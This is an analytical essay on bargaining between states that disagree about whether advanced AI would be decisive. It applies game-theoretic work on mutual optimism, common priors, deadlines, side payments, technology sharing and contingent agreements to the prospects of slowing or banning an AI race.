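Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, examine when the leader in an AI race would join an agreement that restricts AI development and treats both sides equally. They value cooperation at 1 and both defeat and catastrophe at 0. If victory is worth 1.5 and a race has a 10 per cent chance of ending in catastrophe, the leader refuses to join once its chance of winning, provided catastrophe is avoided, passes about 74 per cent. At 80 per cent, racing is worth 1.08 to the leader, slightly more than cooperation. If the chance of catastrophe were 20 per cent, racing would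 be worth only 0.96 and the leader would join.

Aarne and Petrie suggest that the follower could win over a reluctant leader with concessions. By their formula, a leader with an 80 per cent chance of winning and a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe would need no concession if it valued victory at 1.1, a concession worth 0.08 if it valued victory at 1.5, and one worth 0.44 if it valued victory at 2. The size of the concession therefore depends on what states want as well as on what the technology can do. They explain that a state that values every extra unit of territory and resources equally might value victory at between 2 and 10, and that one content with its present position might value it at near 1.

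Both parties may think they are ahead. If each believes it would win a race 65 per cent of the time, an agreement that leaves them level seems to each to lower its chance of winning by 15 points. Two believers with prize gaps of 100 would each give up 15 to save 11, so no agreement of this kind would satisfy both. Two sceptics with gaps of 10 could agree, since each would give up only 1.5 to save the same 11. Andreoni and Madoff found this pattern in lawsuits, where the same overconfidence is more harmful when the prize is more concentrated. A believer and a sceptic who are equally overconfident could still agree, because the believer would need 4 in compensation and the sceptic could pay up to 9.5.

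A believer that is behind could also attack. In a chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Karl Mueller argues that stability depends on what leaders believe about AGI, whether or not those beliefs are true. Fear that a rival is close to a disarming capability could therefore provoke a preventive attack even if no such capability is possible. So a sceptic in the lead has a reason to reassure its rival even if it thinks the rival's fears are absurd.

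### Slowing down or stopping

Mutual restraint in the RAND game slows the race to AGI but doesn't stop it, so one country still develops AGI first and the other comes second. Under a lasting ban, neither country gains anything. Abraham and colleagues do not consider a ban, and they assume that even the country that comes second gains from AGI. One could add a ban to their game by giving the status quo a value of 0 and allowing the payoff from coming second to be negative.

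Suppose the danger is 10, the private cost is 1, and each party would have an even chance of coming first in a race. A party's expected payoff from racing is then the average of its payoffs for coming first (*A*) and second (*B*), minus 11. The table compares four parties.

| Party | *A*, *B* | Prize gap | Gain from slowdown | Gain from ban |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Believer who fears losing | 50, −50 | 100 | 11 | 11 |
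| Believer who hopes to win | 100, 0 | 100 | 11 | −39 |
| Sceptic who expects wide benefits | 55, 45 | 10 | 11 | −39 |
| Sceptic who expects little of anything | 5, −5 | 10 | 11 | 11 |

The two believers behave identically in the race because they have the same prize gap, and both would welcome a slowdown. But one races to avoid subordination and would gladly see the technology disappear, while the other races for what the technology could bring and would lose 39 under a ban. A negotiator who sees only how hard a country is racing cannot tell which kind of believer it is.

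The sceptic who expects wide benefits also opposes a ban, because it wants the technology to exist, though it doesn't much care who comes first. The fearful believer stands to gain only 11 from a ban, so it could offer at most that much, and this sceptic would ask for 39.

*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* argues in its notes that both sides prefer a race to a mutual pause if each would gain more from winning than it would lose from losing, and the chance of disaster is low enough. The post calls this *Deadlock* and adds that the favourite alone can have this preference. Suppose winning is worth 100, losing −100 and disaster −900, and one side would win a race 80 per cent of the time. Under the post's assumptions, that side prefers racing to a ban when the chance of disaster is below about 6 per cent, while its rival prefers a ban whatever the chance of disaster.

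A ban can be unattractive even without a threshold prize. Fudenberg and Koh do not make the comparison, but their pacing model, in which firms earn diffuse profits, also allows it. Suppose the two firms in the earlier example start level with safety research. With current profit set at 1 per unit of time, keeping pace with safety is worth 0.40 to each firm and halting permanently is worth 0.33. If the risk of disaster while racing is 0.75 per unit of time, racing is worth 0.36, so both firms would prefer pacing to racing and racing to a permanent halt. A halt beats racing only if the risk is above 1, whereas pacing beats racing if it is above 0.5.

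Recent proposals for AI fall on both sides of this distinction. Fudenberg and Koh recount that in September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei called for slowing the development of AI capabilities so that safety research and institutions could catch up. The heads of several other American AI companies soon supported the idea. Roussel and colleagues describe a stronger proposal, the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* of October 2025, which calls for prohibiting the development of superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be built safely and the public strongly supports it.

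Roussel and colleagues present their model as a case for a moratorium, but it supports a slowdown much more directly, since a state that pauses in the model can still win. The model cannot show when states would give up superintelligence, because it puts no value on a world without it.

The believer who hopes to win expects 39 from a race. If a temporary ban removed the danger and then let both sides develop the technology at even odds, this believer would expect 50, but later. It should accept the ban if the delay reduces that value by no more than 22 per cent. If it discounts the future by 5 per cent a year, it would accept a ban of almost five years. The fearful believer has no such limit, because its two payoffs average zero, so it loses nothing by waiting. Parties who would both accept a fixed-term ban may therefore disagree about an open-ended one.

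Delay can also reduce the appeal of a slowdown. In the RAND game, restraint doesn't affect when AGI arrives, so the gains of 11 from a slowdown leave out anything the parties lose by waiting.

### Doubting the danger as well as the prize

When only the believer would race, a sceptic that doubts the danger may offer too little to persuade the believer to hold back. People who doubt that the technology would be decisive may doubt some of its dangers but not others. Someone who thinks AI will never become much more capable than people has little reason to fear losing control of a superintelligence, but can still worry about accidents with rushed products or, like Fearon, about terrorists using AI to make weapons. Fearon also fears mass subversion campaigns that would weaken societies from within.

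A small danger that both parties recognize can make a deal possible. In the earlier example where no deal was possible, the sceptic put both the prize gap and the danger at a tenth of the believer's figures, as it might if it thought transformative AI was only a tenth as likely. The believer demanded 7 and the sceptic would offer only 3. If both also expect to lose 2 to an ordinary danger, such as terrorism, when anyone hurries, the believer's demand falls to 5 and the sceptic's offer rises to 5, so they can just agree. A negotiator may therefore do better to emphasize dangers that do not depend on a decisive breakthrough.

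Those dangers favour a slowdown only if hurrying increases them. If terrorists could misuse AI just as easily after a slow, careful programme, a slowdown would not reduce that danger. Some analysts think a slowdown could even be harmful. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Sarah Kreps argues that the risk of miscalculation is greatest during a long period in which states cannot tell how close their rivals are to AGI. A faster and more open race might then be safer. Miles Brundage, in the same collection, argues that speed is dangerous because it leads companies and countries to neglect safety and security. A party that accepted Kreps's argument could assign the danger from hurrying a negative value. If it put that danger at −5 and the private cost at 1, a slowdown would leave it 4 worse off than a two-sided race.

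Expected gains from ordinary AI products can have a similar effect. A sceptic that puts the danger at 1 gains only 2 from ending a two-sided race. If slower development would cost it 3 in lost sales and productivity, it will refuse to slow down without compensation. A believer that puts the danger at 10 gains 11 and can easily compensate the sceptic. The side payment then goes from the believer to the sceptic, the reverse of its direction when only the believer would race.

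### Assumptions behind the conditions

The conditions assume risk neutrality, meaning that each party values a certain 50 as much as an even chance of 100 or nothing. Yildiz notes that risk aversion makes settlements more likely when the main uncertainty is how a judge will rule, because a settlement replaces a gamble with a known sum. A slowdown, however, leaves each party with an even chance of coming first, so a risk-averse party still faces the gamble over the prize.

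Risk aversion would make it easier to agree to share the prize. If a party's satisfaction rises with the square root of its payoff, an even chance of 100 or nothing is worth the same to it as a certain 25. Two such believers facing a race at even odds would both prefer any split that gave each of them more than 25, even before they considered the danger. A ban also removes the gamble, so it would appeal even more to a cautious believer who fears losing, but one who hopes to win would still have to give up a chance worth 25.

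A second assumption is that a payment is worth as much to the receiver as to the giver. Real concessions may be worth more to one side than to the other. When the sceptic would pay only 3 and the believer asks for 7, they can still agree if the sceptic can give up something that it values at 3 and the believer values at 7 or more. The deal that worked, in which the sceptic would pay up to 12, fails if the believer values each unit of what the sceptic can offer at less than about 0.58. If the believer thinks its survival is at stake, perhaps nothing the sceptic can offer will be enough.

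The two sides may also fail to agree because concessions come only in large pieces. If the believer will accept no less than 7 and the sceptic will give up no more than 12, they cannot agree when the only concessions available are worth 5 and 15. Making half of the larger concession, or making it for only half the time, would allow a deal, but some concessions are difficult to divide.

The lawsuit formula applies to a final event such as a verdict, and Yildiz warns that it can mislead when parties disagree about who will have more bargaining power later in the talks. In Yildiz's model, two parties who will stay optimistic for long enough about their future bargaining power reach agreement at once. Both expect so much from waiting that the range of terms they would both accept is narrow, so having more bargaining power would gain either of them little. This result is less reassuring for an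 arms race, because the believer and the sceptic disagree about what happens if the talks fail altogether. Ali found, in work that Yildiz reviews, that with three or more parties even constant optimism can cause delay, though the delay becomes very short when offers follow each other quickly.

Finally, the conditions assume that each state is a single decision-maker. Suppose a believer's government would accept 7 for restraint, but a legislature has to approve the deal and its deciding members put the prize gap at 150. The least the believer's side will accept rises to 17, above the sceptic's maximum of 12, so the deal fails even though the two governments could have agreed. Roussel and colleagues say their model leaves out such domestic contests, and note that an American governing party facing elections every four years may put short-term advantage ahead of the country's long-term interest.

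Decision-makers may also expect to gain different things than the people they represent. A commenter on *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma* points out that building superintelligence quickly could determine whether an individual leader dies of old age or lives almost forever. The post's author replies that most government decision-makers are probably not thinking about this yet, though the heads of AI companies may be. Companies also have a commercial interest in the terms of a deal. Fudenberg and Koh mention critics who warn that government intervention to slow AI could mainly protect the profits of established firms. A leading company might therefore favour a slowdown that preserves its lead and oppose one that lets rivals catch up, however valuable its government thinks winning would be.

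## Whether the disagreement survives the negotiation

So far we have assumed that the believer and the sceptic keep their beliefs throughout the talks. But each hears what the other offers and refuses, and a sensible party would wonder why. An honest exchange of information would end the dispute if they share a common prior, and so disagree only because they know different things, but it may not help if their priors differ.

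In 1976 Robert Aumann proved that if two people have a common prior and their estimates are common knowledge, the estimates must be equal. Estimates are common knowledge when each person knows both, knows that the other knows them, and so on without end. Paul Milgrom and Nancy Stokey extended the idea to markets in 1982. Under their *no-trade theorem*, rational traders with a common prior who are already satisfied with their holdings won't trade again just because they receive private information, since anyone who is offered a trade should ask what the other side has learned. Yildiz points out that real traders trade on news all the time. Aumann recognized that people who respect each other's opinions can still disagree strongly about probabilities.

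### A game that nobody should play

The historian Geoffrey Blainey popularized the view that wars come from *mutual optimism*, in which each side expects to do better by fighting than by settling. In *Mutual Optimism and War* (2007), the political scientists Fey and Ramsay tested the logic of this explanation, starting with a dice game. Alice and Bob each roll a die and see only their own number. If both agree to play, each pays a fee of less than one sixth, and the player with the higher number wins 1 from the other. Neither wins anything in a tie. If either declines to play, nobody gains or loses.

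The table gives a player's average result before the fee.

| Own roll | Rival plays with any roll | Rival plays with 4, 5 or 6 | Rival plays only with 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.17 | −0.67 | −1 |
| 5 | 0.50 | 0 | −1 |
| 6 | 0.83 | 0.67 | 0 |

If Alice thinks only about her own die, she will play with a 4 or higher. But she can work out that Bob will do the same. If Bob plays only with a 4, 5 or 6, her 4 can never win and her 5 only breaks even before the fee, so she should play only with a 6. Bob reasons the same way. They would then play only when both roll a 6, and they would tie and each lose the fee, so neither plays, whatever they roll.

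Fey and Ramsay prove a general version for two countries that share a common prior and process information rationally. If both countries know when a war is about to happen, no equilibrium contains a war. The theorem depends on two assumptions about how wars start:

- War happens only if both countries choose to stand firm.
- If one country stands firm, the other can still obtain a settlement, on terms that don't depend on who asked for it.

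The proof compares the two countries' combined gains from war and from settling. Whenever they fight, each must expect to gain more from war than from settling, even after its losses from fighting. But averaged over all the situations in which they fight, their chances of winning add up to 1, and so do their shares of a settlement. War therefore can't be better than settling for both countries, so at least one of them should have settled.

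The result still holds if the countries are irrational in some ways, such as ignoring bad news or failing to notice what silence implies. Fey and Ramsay compare the situation to countries having a hotline. If both know war is coming, at least one will want to call with a proposal that the other will accept.

### A gamble on a low offer

Slantchev and Tarar reply in *Mutual Optimism as a Rationalist Explanation of War* (2011) that optimism can cause war by encouraging a state to offer too little. In the standard model they defend, a state makes a single offer to a dissatisfied rival, which can accept or fight. The rival knows whether it is strong or weak, but the state making the offer doesn't.

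Suppose the prize is worth 100 and war would do 10 worth of damage to each side. A strong rival would win 75 per cent of the time, so it will accept nothing below 65. A weak one would win 25 per cent of the time and will accept 15. If the state offers 65, it is sure of peace and keeps 35. If it offers 15, a weak rival accepts and the state keeps 85, but a strong rival fights, and the war is worth only 15 to the state.

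The low offer is better if the state puts the chance that its rival is strong below a critical level. This level is the difference between the two types' chances of winning, divided by that difference plus the combined costs of war. Here it is 50/70, or about 71 per cent. At even odds the state expects 50 from the low offer and 35 from the safe one, so it makes the low offer, and war follows half the time. If war cost each side 25 instead of 10, the critical level would fall to 50 per cent.

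Fey and Ramsay objected that war happens in models of this kind only because the state can't make a second offer. Once the rival refuses the low offer, the state knows the rival is strong and would gladly offer more. Slantchev and Tarar answer that if the rival has three possible levels of strength, the state may still be optimistic enough after one refusal to try another low offer. They also argue that if the state could always prevent war by making another offer, it would never need to concede anything.

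They see the same flaw in Fey and Ramsay's theorem, which allows one country to impose a settlement that the other considers worse than war. For example, suppose a settlement would give the first country 80 percent of the prize and the second 20 percent, and the second country considers war worth 25 percent. The second country would rather fight, but the first can prevent war by choosing to negotiate.

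Slantchev and Tarar also doubt that results about trade apply to crises. A trader with good private information wants to look weak so that someone will take the other side of the trade, whereas a strong state in a crisis wants to look strong to get better terms without fighting. A weak state has reason to imitate the strong one, so willingness to fight reveals much less than willingness to play the dice game.

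In *Mutual Optimism and Choosing to Fight*, Fey and Ramsay (2011) drop the assumption that both countries must choose to fight for a war to occur. They find that if either country can start a war alone, optimism on one side is enough to create a risk of war, so wars can occur without mutual optimism. They compare this to an office shared by two students. The light may be on when both are in, but either can turn it on alone.

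An arms race is closer to this second case, because either party can accelerate alone but mutual restraint requires both to agree. Fey and Ramsay's theorem therefore doesn't rule out a race, even between perfectly rational rivals with a common prior. As in the dice game, each party should still ask what the other's willingness to race, or to make concessions for restraint, reveals about what it knows.

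### Different information or different priors

In *Bargaining and the Nature of War* (Smith and Stam 2004), two states negotiate while they fight, and they start with different priors about who would win if the war continued to the end. They can disagree even with the same information because they have different beliefs about how the world works, and the fighting gives both of them evidence. Smith and Stam find that a dispute is less likely to lead to a new war if the previous war was long, which makes sense if a long war teaches the two sides more about each other.

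Fey and Ramsay (2005), in *The Common Priors Assumption*, object that attributing war to different priors explains very little. In their view, it is close to saying that states fight because they like to. A theorist who assumes a common prior has to explain where a disagreement came from and what would end it.

They also argue that a common prior allows more disagreement than Smith and Stam suppose. Rational parties' estimates can even diverge after both learn the same fact. In one of their examples, six situations are equally likely, and country A would win a war in situations 1 and 2. The true situation is 2. A knows only that the situation is 2, 5 or 6, and B knows only that it is 2, 3 or 5, so both put A's chance of winning at one third. Then both learn that the situation isn't 3. A learns nothing new from this, but B now puts A's chance at one half. So if two governments watch the same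 AI demonstration and draw different conclusions, that alone doesn't show that they have different priors.

In *Divergent Beliefs in "Bargaining and the Nature of War"*, Smith and Stam (2006) defended different priors as a useful way to study how rational opponents who disagree might settle their differences during a war. Fey and Ramsay proved in 2007 that any model with different priors and fully rational parties is equivalent to one in which the parties share a prior but process information imperfectly. They called the choice between the two kinds of model largely a matter of taste.

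Fey and Ramsay's complaint is strong when someone invokes different priors only after talks have failed, because one can explain any failure that way. It is weaker if the parties stated their beliefs beforehand, as governments and AI researchers often do.

Yildiz gives several reasons to expect different priors about one-off events. Two people's beliefs tend to merge if they watch the same experiment many times and agree on how its results relate to the truth, but few disputes meet those conditions. The parties to a lawsuit may know exactly how often a judge has sided with defendants, but a plaintiff who thinks the case is special can reasonably give that record little weight. There is no neutral way to decide which past cases resemble the present one.

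A dispute about a technology that nobody has built involves both kinds of disagreement. A government may have private information about unreleased models, the progress of its own programme or its rival's weaknesses, all of which it could in principle disclose. But no experiment has yet tested the believer's four premises together. Aschenbrenner cites the Gulf War and Ding cites electricity. Both precedents are public knowledge, and the two writers disagree about which is relevant.

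Fey and Ramsay could answer that education and experience are a kind of private information, so the two writers might share a prior. That may be formally correct, but negotiators can't exchange everything that has shaped their judgement. So in a negotiation, it seems better to describe the dispute over whether the technology is decisive as a difference in priors, and disputes over how far each side has got as a result of private information.

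### What an offer reveals

If the sceptic suspects that the believer has secret evidence, a generous offer can backfire. The following derivation uses the earlier case in which both parties would race, the leader would win 70 per cent of the time, and an agreement would make the odds even. The sceptic leads, and it thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that the technology is decisive. It puts the prize gap at 100 if the technology is decisive and zero if it isn't, so its expected prize gap is 10.

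By signing, the sceptic would give up a fifth of its prize gap of 10, or 2. It would save 3, because it puts the danger of the race at 2 and the private cost at 1. It would therefore sign without being paid. The believer, which puts the prize gap at 100, the danger at 10 and the private cost at 1, would gain 31.

Now the believer, hoping to settle quickly, offers 10 for the sceptic's signature. The sceptic wonders why its rival would pay so much. Suppose it thinks that a rival with alarming test results would make such an offer 80 per cent of the time, and a rival without them 20 per cent of the time. It should raise its estimate that the technology is decisive from 10 to 31 per cent. Its prize gap rises to 31, and it now needs a payment of about 3 before it will sign. If the offer convinced it that the technology was certain to be decisive, it would need 17 and would turn down the 10.

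The offer also makes the agreement harder to keep. If accelerating alone would raise the sceptic's chance of coming first by a fifth, the sceptic would lose 1 by breaking the agreement under its original belief. It would gain about 3 if it thought there was a 31 per cent chance that the technology was decisive, and 17 if it were fully convinced.

If the parties differ only in their priors, and the sceptic already knows what the believer thinks, the offer gives the sceptic no reason to change its mind. It still puts the chance at 10 per cent and is willing to sign for nothing. But it may hold out for more, because it knows how much the believer has to gain.

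The believer may not know whether its rival is really a sceptic. A secret believer in the leader's position would demand 17, while a real sceptic would accept a token payment. Paying 17 guarantees an agreement and leaves the believer with 14 of its gain of 31. If it offers only a token, it keeps almost all of the 31 when the rival is a sceptic but gets a race when the rival is a secret believer. By the same reasoning as in Slantchev and Tarar's model, it should make the low offer if it thinks the rival is less than about 55 per cent likely to be a secret believer. A race can therefore follow even though the two sides could have agreed on any payment between 17 and 31.

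Either side may have a motive to misrepresent its beliefs. A leader that expects concessions for giving up its lead gains by claiming to believe the technology is decisive, while a party that expects to make concessions for its rival's restraint gains by claiming to doubt it. Yildiz, in *Waiting to Persuade* (2004), similarly expects negotiators with private beliefs to build a reputation for being optimistic and hard to convince. A government's statements during talks are therefore weak evidence of whether it believes the technology is decisive, particularly if they would improve its terms.

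Each side may also misjudge how the other will interpret an offer. Acemoglu and Wolitzky (2023), in *Mistrust, Misperception, and Misunderstanding*, distinguish uncertainty about an adversary's aims or strength from uncertainty about its beliefs, including what it believes about others, and analyse how each can lead to conflict. A believer may offer a large payment thinking that this only expresses an opinion the sceptic already knows, while the sceptic takes the offer as evidence of a secret research result.

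### Whether the believer should persuade

Trying to convert the sceptic can be a mistake for the believer, as the earlier example of a race that only the believer would run shows. The private cost of accelerating was 3, and the sceptic put the prize gap at 10 and the danger at 1. The sceptic would pay at most 3 for the believer's restraint, but the believer wanted 7.

The most the sceptic would pay rises by 1 for every 5 points the believer adds to the sceptic's estimate of the prize gap. To get its price of 7, the believer would have to raise that estimate from 10 to 30. But once the estimate passes 15, the sceptic will respond to a race by racing too, before it is willing to pay the believer's price. At 15, it would pay only 4.

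Persuading the sceptic might still lead to an agreement. Once both parties would race, both would gain from mutual restraint and neither would have to pay the other, which makes a deal easier to sign. But the sceptic would also have more reason to break it. If the sceptic now put the prize gap at 30, it would gain 2 by doing so while the believer kept the deal. At its original estimate of 10, it would have lost 2.

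Persuading the sceptic about the danger works much better. If it comes to think the danger is 5 instead of 1 and still puts the prize gap at 10, it will pay 7 and has no new reason to race. But evidence of the danger may also persuade it that the prize gap is larger. A demonstration that AI can escape its developers' control may suggest that AI is powerful enough to be worth having, as Aschenbrenner's argument about governments implies.

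A party that believes the technology is decisive may prefer to say little about it, especially if it has private evidence. It also can't assume that a rival that seems unimpressed has learned nothing, because the rival may be hiding its interest, as Stalin may have been when he professed indifference to the atomic bomb. If the two sides differ only in their priors, the believer has less to lose by talking, because its opinions give the sceptic no new information. New evidence can still change both sides' estimates. Suppose a test result is four times as likely if the technology is decisive. A believer that starts at 90 per cent moves to 97, and a sceptic that starts at 10 moves to 31. They still disagree widely, but the sceptic now has a much stronger reason to race.

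### Waiting to be proved right

A party that expects new evidence to support its view may prefer to wait. In Yildiz's bargaining model, two parties divide a sum that shrinks with each round of delay. The party that makes the next offer is chosen at random, and a party that expects to make more offers thinks its bargaining position is stronger. Parties who will stay optimistic for long enough reach agreement immediately.

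In *Waiting to Persuade*, the parties instead learn from each round. A party that thinks it has the stronger position expects coming events to show this, and hopes its rival will then accept its terms. Its rival expects the opposite. Both wait, although they know that some terms would leave each of them better off if they agreed now. They can't settle on those terms because they disagree about what the coming rounds will show.

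Suppose each round of delay reduces the value of a deal by 1 per cent. One party expects to make 70 per cent of the offers, while its rival thinks that party will make only 20 per cent. At first, each holds its view as firmly as if it had already watched ten rounds. By Yildiz's formulas, they will settle between the fifth and twelfth rounds, when their estimates are still between 23 and 33 percentage points apart, down from 50. Their disagreement would stay large enough to cause some delay until about round 485, but they settle much earlier because each has become slower to change its mind, so its rival has less to gain by waiting.

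If the parties start with the same estimates but hold them as firmly as if they had watched a hundred rounds, they settle immediately. Stubborn parties can therefore reach agreement sooner than open-minded ones. In some cases, waiting to persuade the other side uses up about 17 per cent of the value of an agreement.

Lawsuits provide some evidence for this pattern. In the Florida malpractice cases mentioned earlier, settlements came after an average delay of 1.7 years. Yasutora Watanabe's model, in which the two sides start optimistic and learn as they negotiate, fits the timing well. But the model was fitted to those cases, so this is not an independent test.

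The believer and the sceptic have similar reasons to delay a deal. The believer may expect the next generation of AI to convince the sceptic, while the sceptic expects disappointing results to make the believer less enthusiastic. But they keep racing in the meantime, which exposes both to the shared danger, and a sceptic that is eventually convinced may race harder. If no deal would satisfy both, firm beliefs only prolong the deadlock.

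### A deadline that only one side can see

Deadlines can cause even longer delays. If the parties get nothing unless they agree by a certain date, whoever makes the last offer can demand almost everything. Each party may wait because it expects to make that offer. If each thinks it has a 65 per cent chance of doing so, both will wait as long as the delay destroys less than about 23 per cent of the value. If each is certain, they may wait until about half the value is gone. Negotiators call this the *deadline effect*, and it is common in both laboratory experiments and real talks.

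Simsek and Yildiz found that the tendency to delay agreement until a deadline is weaker when nobody is sure when the deadline will arrive. This seems encouraging for an arms race, where the deadline may be the moment one party crosses the technological threshold. Waiting is dangerous if the other party might cross it at any time and no longer need a deal.

The sceptic doesn't think the technology sets a deadline for the negotiation, and this can prevent an agreement that a shared fear of the deadline would have produced. Suppose an agreement is worth 100 in total and each party thinks it has a 65 per cent chance of dictating the terms next year. If both believe there is a 30 per cent chance that the technology will reach the decisive threshold first and make the agreement worthless, each expects 45.5 from waiting. These add up to 91, so they can agree today. If the sceptic instead puts the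 chance at 2 per cent, it expects 63.7 from waiting. The total is then about 109, which is more than there is to divide, so they wait.

The example assumes that neither side would gain from reaching the threshold. If the side that believes the technology is decisive is also ahead, it may expect to win and so have its own reason to wait. Yildiz reviews a similarly structured model by John Thanassoulis, in which a seller and a buyer negotiate over a good but disagree about whether a second buyer exists. If a second buyer appeared, the seller would get the good's full value. Each day without one makes both sides think a second buyer is less likely to exist, and eventually they agree on a price.

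Suppose the seller thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that a second buyer exists, and the buyer thinks the chance is 20 per cent. Any second buyer would turn up at a rate of 20 per cent a year. By the model's formulas, the two will wait if delay costs less than about 3 per cent of the value a year. In an arms race, a side that is ahead and believes the technology is decisive is in the seller's position, but it is waiting for the threshold instead of a second buyer. If the threshold doesn't arrive, that side should slowly lose confidence and become easier to deal with. If the race is so dangerous that both sides lose more than a few per cent a year, they have a reason to settle sooner, but only if both recognize the danger.

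A threshold also differs from a court date or the end of a contract because the parties may not recognize it until one of them has crossed it. Litigants know when the trial is, so they can delay and still settle just before it. Rivals who plan to settle just before the threshold would have to agree on where it is, which is part of what the believer and the sceptic dispute.

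## What terms could be agreed, and whether they would hold

The believer badly wants some things that the sceptic would give up for little in return, so both might sign several kinds of deal. The believer could offer money, access to chips and markets, knowledge, or promises that take effect only if one side turns out to be right. Reaching a deal is often easier than keeping it. No court can force the two states to comply, so each needs to believe that the other will keep complying even when it could gain by stopping.

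### Paying the sceptic to stay out

The earlier examples dealt with payments for a slowdown, but a believer could also pay the sceptic to hold back while it races ahead itself. In the earlier race where accelerating costs each side 1, both accelerate. The believer gets 39 if the sceptic races and 59 if the sceptic holds back, so it would pay up to 20 for the sceptic's restraint. The sceptic gets 39 by racing and 38 by holding back, so it would accept anything above 1. At any price between 1 and 20, both would expect to gain. The danger would remain, though, because the believer would still be hurrying.

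The payment is hard to schedule. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager 2022), a draft paper on technology races, explains that if the leader pays everything at once, the laggard can take the money and race anyway. If the leader pays in instalments, its lead grows while the laggard holds back, until the laggard can't catch up and the leader has no reason to keep paying. A laggard that foresees this will return to the race one step earlier, while it still has a chance. The leader foresees that too and stops paying a step before. The same reasoning applies at every earlier step, so they never make the deal. Payments do work in some versions of the model, for example when discoveries are so rare that the leader will probably keep paying for a long time.

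Stafford and Trager assume that both sides hold the same beliefs about the threshold. A sceptic expects followers to catch up fairly easily, so it has less reason to fear losing its place in the race. It may therefore accept instalments that a believer would refuse. If the technology proves decisive, the payments will stop and the sceptic will no longer be able to credibly threaten to resume racing.

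### Trading limits for access

The believer could instead offer things that the sceptic wants for their own sake. A sceptic that expects diffuse gains from the technology wants chips for its factories and hospitals, foreign customers and access to good models. It may not much mind a ceiling on the largest training runs. Suppose the sceptic would lose 3 from a ceiling and gain 12 from extra chips, while the believer would gain 20 from the ceiling. The exchange benefits both as long as the believer loses less than 20 by supplying the chips.

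But the believer's expected loss from supplying chips depends on how much it thinks they would help the sceptic in the race, since the chips that run a hospital's models can also train a frontier model. If the believer has a prize gap of 100 and thinks the chips would raise the sceptic's chance of coming first by 5 percentage points, its expected loss is 5. If it thinks they would raise that chance by 25 points, its expected loss is 25 and it won't sell. The sceptic, with a prize gap of 10, would value the same 25 points at 2.5, so it could easily conclude that the believer's real aim is to hold it back. Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, describe the general dilemma that states may want to limit a technology's military uses but don't want to lose its valuable civilian ones.

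Renting out access is safer for the believer than selling chips. Stafford and Trager mention letting the laggard use the technology through an API, an online connection that lets customers run a model without possessing it. But the believer could cut that connection overnight, just as it could stop an instalment. Chips in the sceptic's own data centres give the sceptic better security because it would keep them if the deal collapsed. The believer sees them as dangerous for the same reason.

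States often fail to link issues even when a trade seems possible. Fearon cites work by James Morrow that attributes many of these failures to private information. A believer that offers many chips in exchange for a ceiling has this problem, because the sceptic may wonder what the believer has learned about the frontier.

### Sharing the technology

Stafford and Trager themselves propose that the leader share knowledge as its side of the deal. In their model, each discovery immediately benefits the state that makes it. At an unknown point, one more discovery produces transformative AI, which gives the first state to reach it a lasting gain and imposes a lasting loss on the other. Research also occasionally causes accidents that harm both states.

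Under the agreement, the laggard stops its research. Whenever the leader makes a discovery, it hands over an older one, so its lead stays the same size. The laggard gets tested technology without having to develop it, the leader is sure to reach transformative AI first, and accidents become rarer because only one side is experimenting. If either breaks the terms, both go back to racing.

Sharing can work where paying in instalments fails because the laggard never falls further behind. Its threat to resume racing is as strong in the tenth year as in the first, so the leader still has a reason to share. Sharing has the clearest advantage over payment when ordinary discoveries come quickly but transformative AI is probably a long way off.

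If ordinary discoveries are valuable enough to keep even a distant laggard in the race, though, a deal is possible only when the lead is neither too small nor too large. The leader will share only with a rival close enough to threaten it, and the laggard will accept only if it is far enough behind. In one of Stafford and Trager's examples, the two sides reach a deal when the lead is two discoveries. With a lead of one, the laggard prefers to race, and with a lead of three or more, the leader does. When Stafford and Trager cut the loser's loss from 4 to 1 per period, no lead produced a deal. The laggard would have accepted second place at any distance, but the leader no longer feared losing enough to share anything.

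Stafford and Trager don't consider what happens if the two sides disagree about the size of that loss, but their two examples suggest an answer. Suppose the leader is a believer that expects a loss of 4 and the laggard is a sceptic that expects a loss of 1. The believer will share at a lead of one or two, and the sceptic will accept at any lead, so they can now agree at either lead. If the sceptic leads instead, it won't share at any lead, so no agreement is possible.

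The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is one historical case. The United States and the Soviet Union first drafted it as a simple ban on spreading the bomb. Other states objected to a permanent division between countries with nuclear weapons and countries without them, and several of the objectors could probably have built a bomb within a decade. The two superpowers began revising the draft in the second half of 1967, and the final version of 1968 promised civilian nuclear technology to states that gave up weapons. About 40 countries can now make a bomb, and nine have done so.

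How much the supply of reactors contributed to this restraint is uncertain. The historian Dane Swango argues that the United States had not committed itself to helping states that renounced the bomb, and it also helped some that stayed outside the treaty. Some studies find that states receiving civilian nuclear help became more likely to seek weapons, though one of these also finds that joining the treaty made a weapons programme less likely. Alliances also protected many of the states that abstained. The nuclear powers already had their bombs, whereas a laggard in an AI race would have to let its rival reach the threshold first. A sceptic might accept that, but a believer would find it very hard.

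Either side could also cheat. In one extension of the model, the laggard can do research in secret while still receiving the leader's technology. The agreement still holds for some parameter values, especially if transformative AI is many periods away or if accidents are costly or likely to expose the secret work. In another extension, the laggard can't see the leader's discoveries, so the leader hands one over on a fixed schedule. This agreement can also hold, but an unlucky leader may run out of discoveries to hand over, and the laggard can't tell bad luck from cheating.

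Even when everyone complies with the agreement, the party that is ahead keeps the last discovery, which produces transformative AI. Ronald Reagan's offer to share missile defences with the Soviet Union raised a similar doubt about whether the side that was ahead would hand over what mattered most.

### Agreements that depend on warning signs

A *contingent agreement* is one whose terms depend on how a disputed fact turns out. Suppose the sceptic would lose 30 by accepting a strict ceiling on AI development and the believer would gain 30. The sceptic won't accept the ceiling today, but the two parties might agree to impose it if an AI system passes tests within five years that the parties choose in advance. If no system passes, the believer would make trade concessions that gain the sceptic 10 and lose the believer 10.

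| Party | Its estimate that the sign will appear | If it appears | If it doesn't | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Believer | 80% | 30 | −10 | 22 |
| Sceptic | 10% | −30 | 10 | 6 |

Both expect to gain because each expects the other to pay more. The disagreement that makes an ordinary cap so hard to negotiate makes this deal attractive. If both put the chance at 25 per cent, neither would expect to gain anything.

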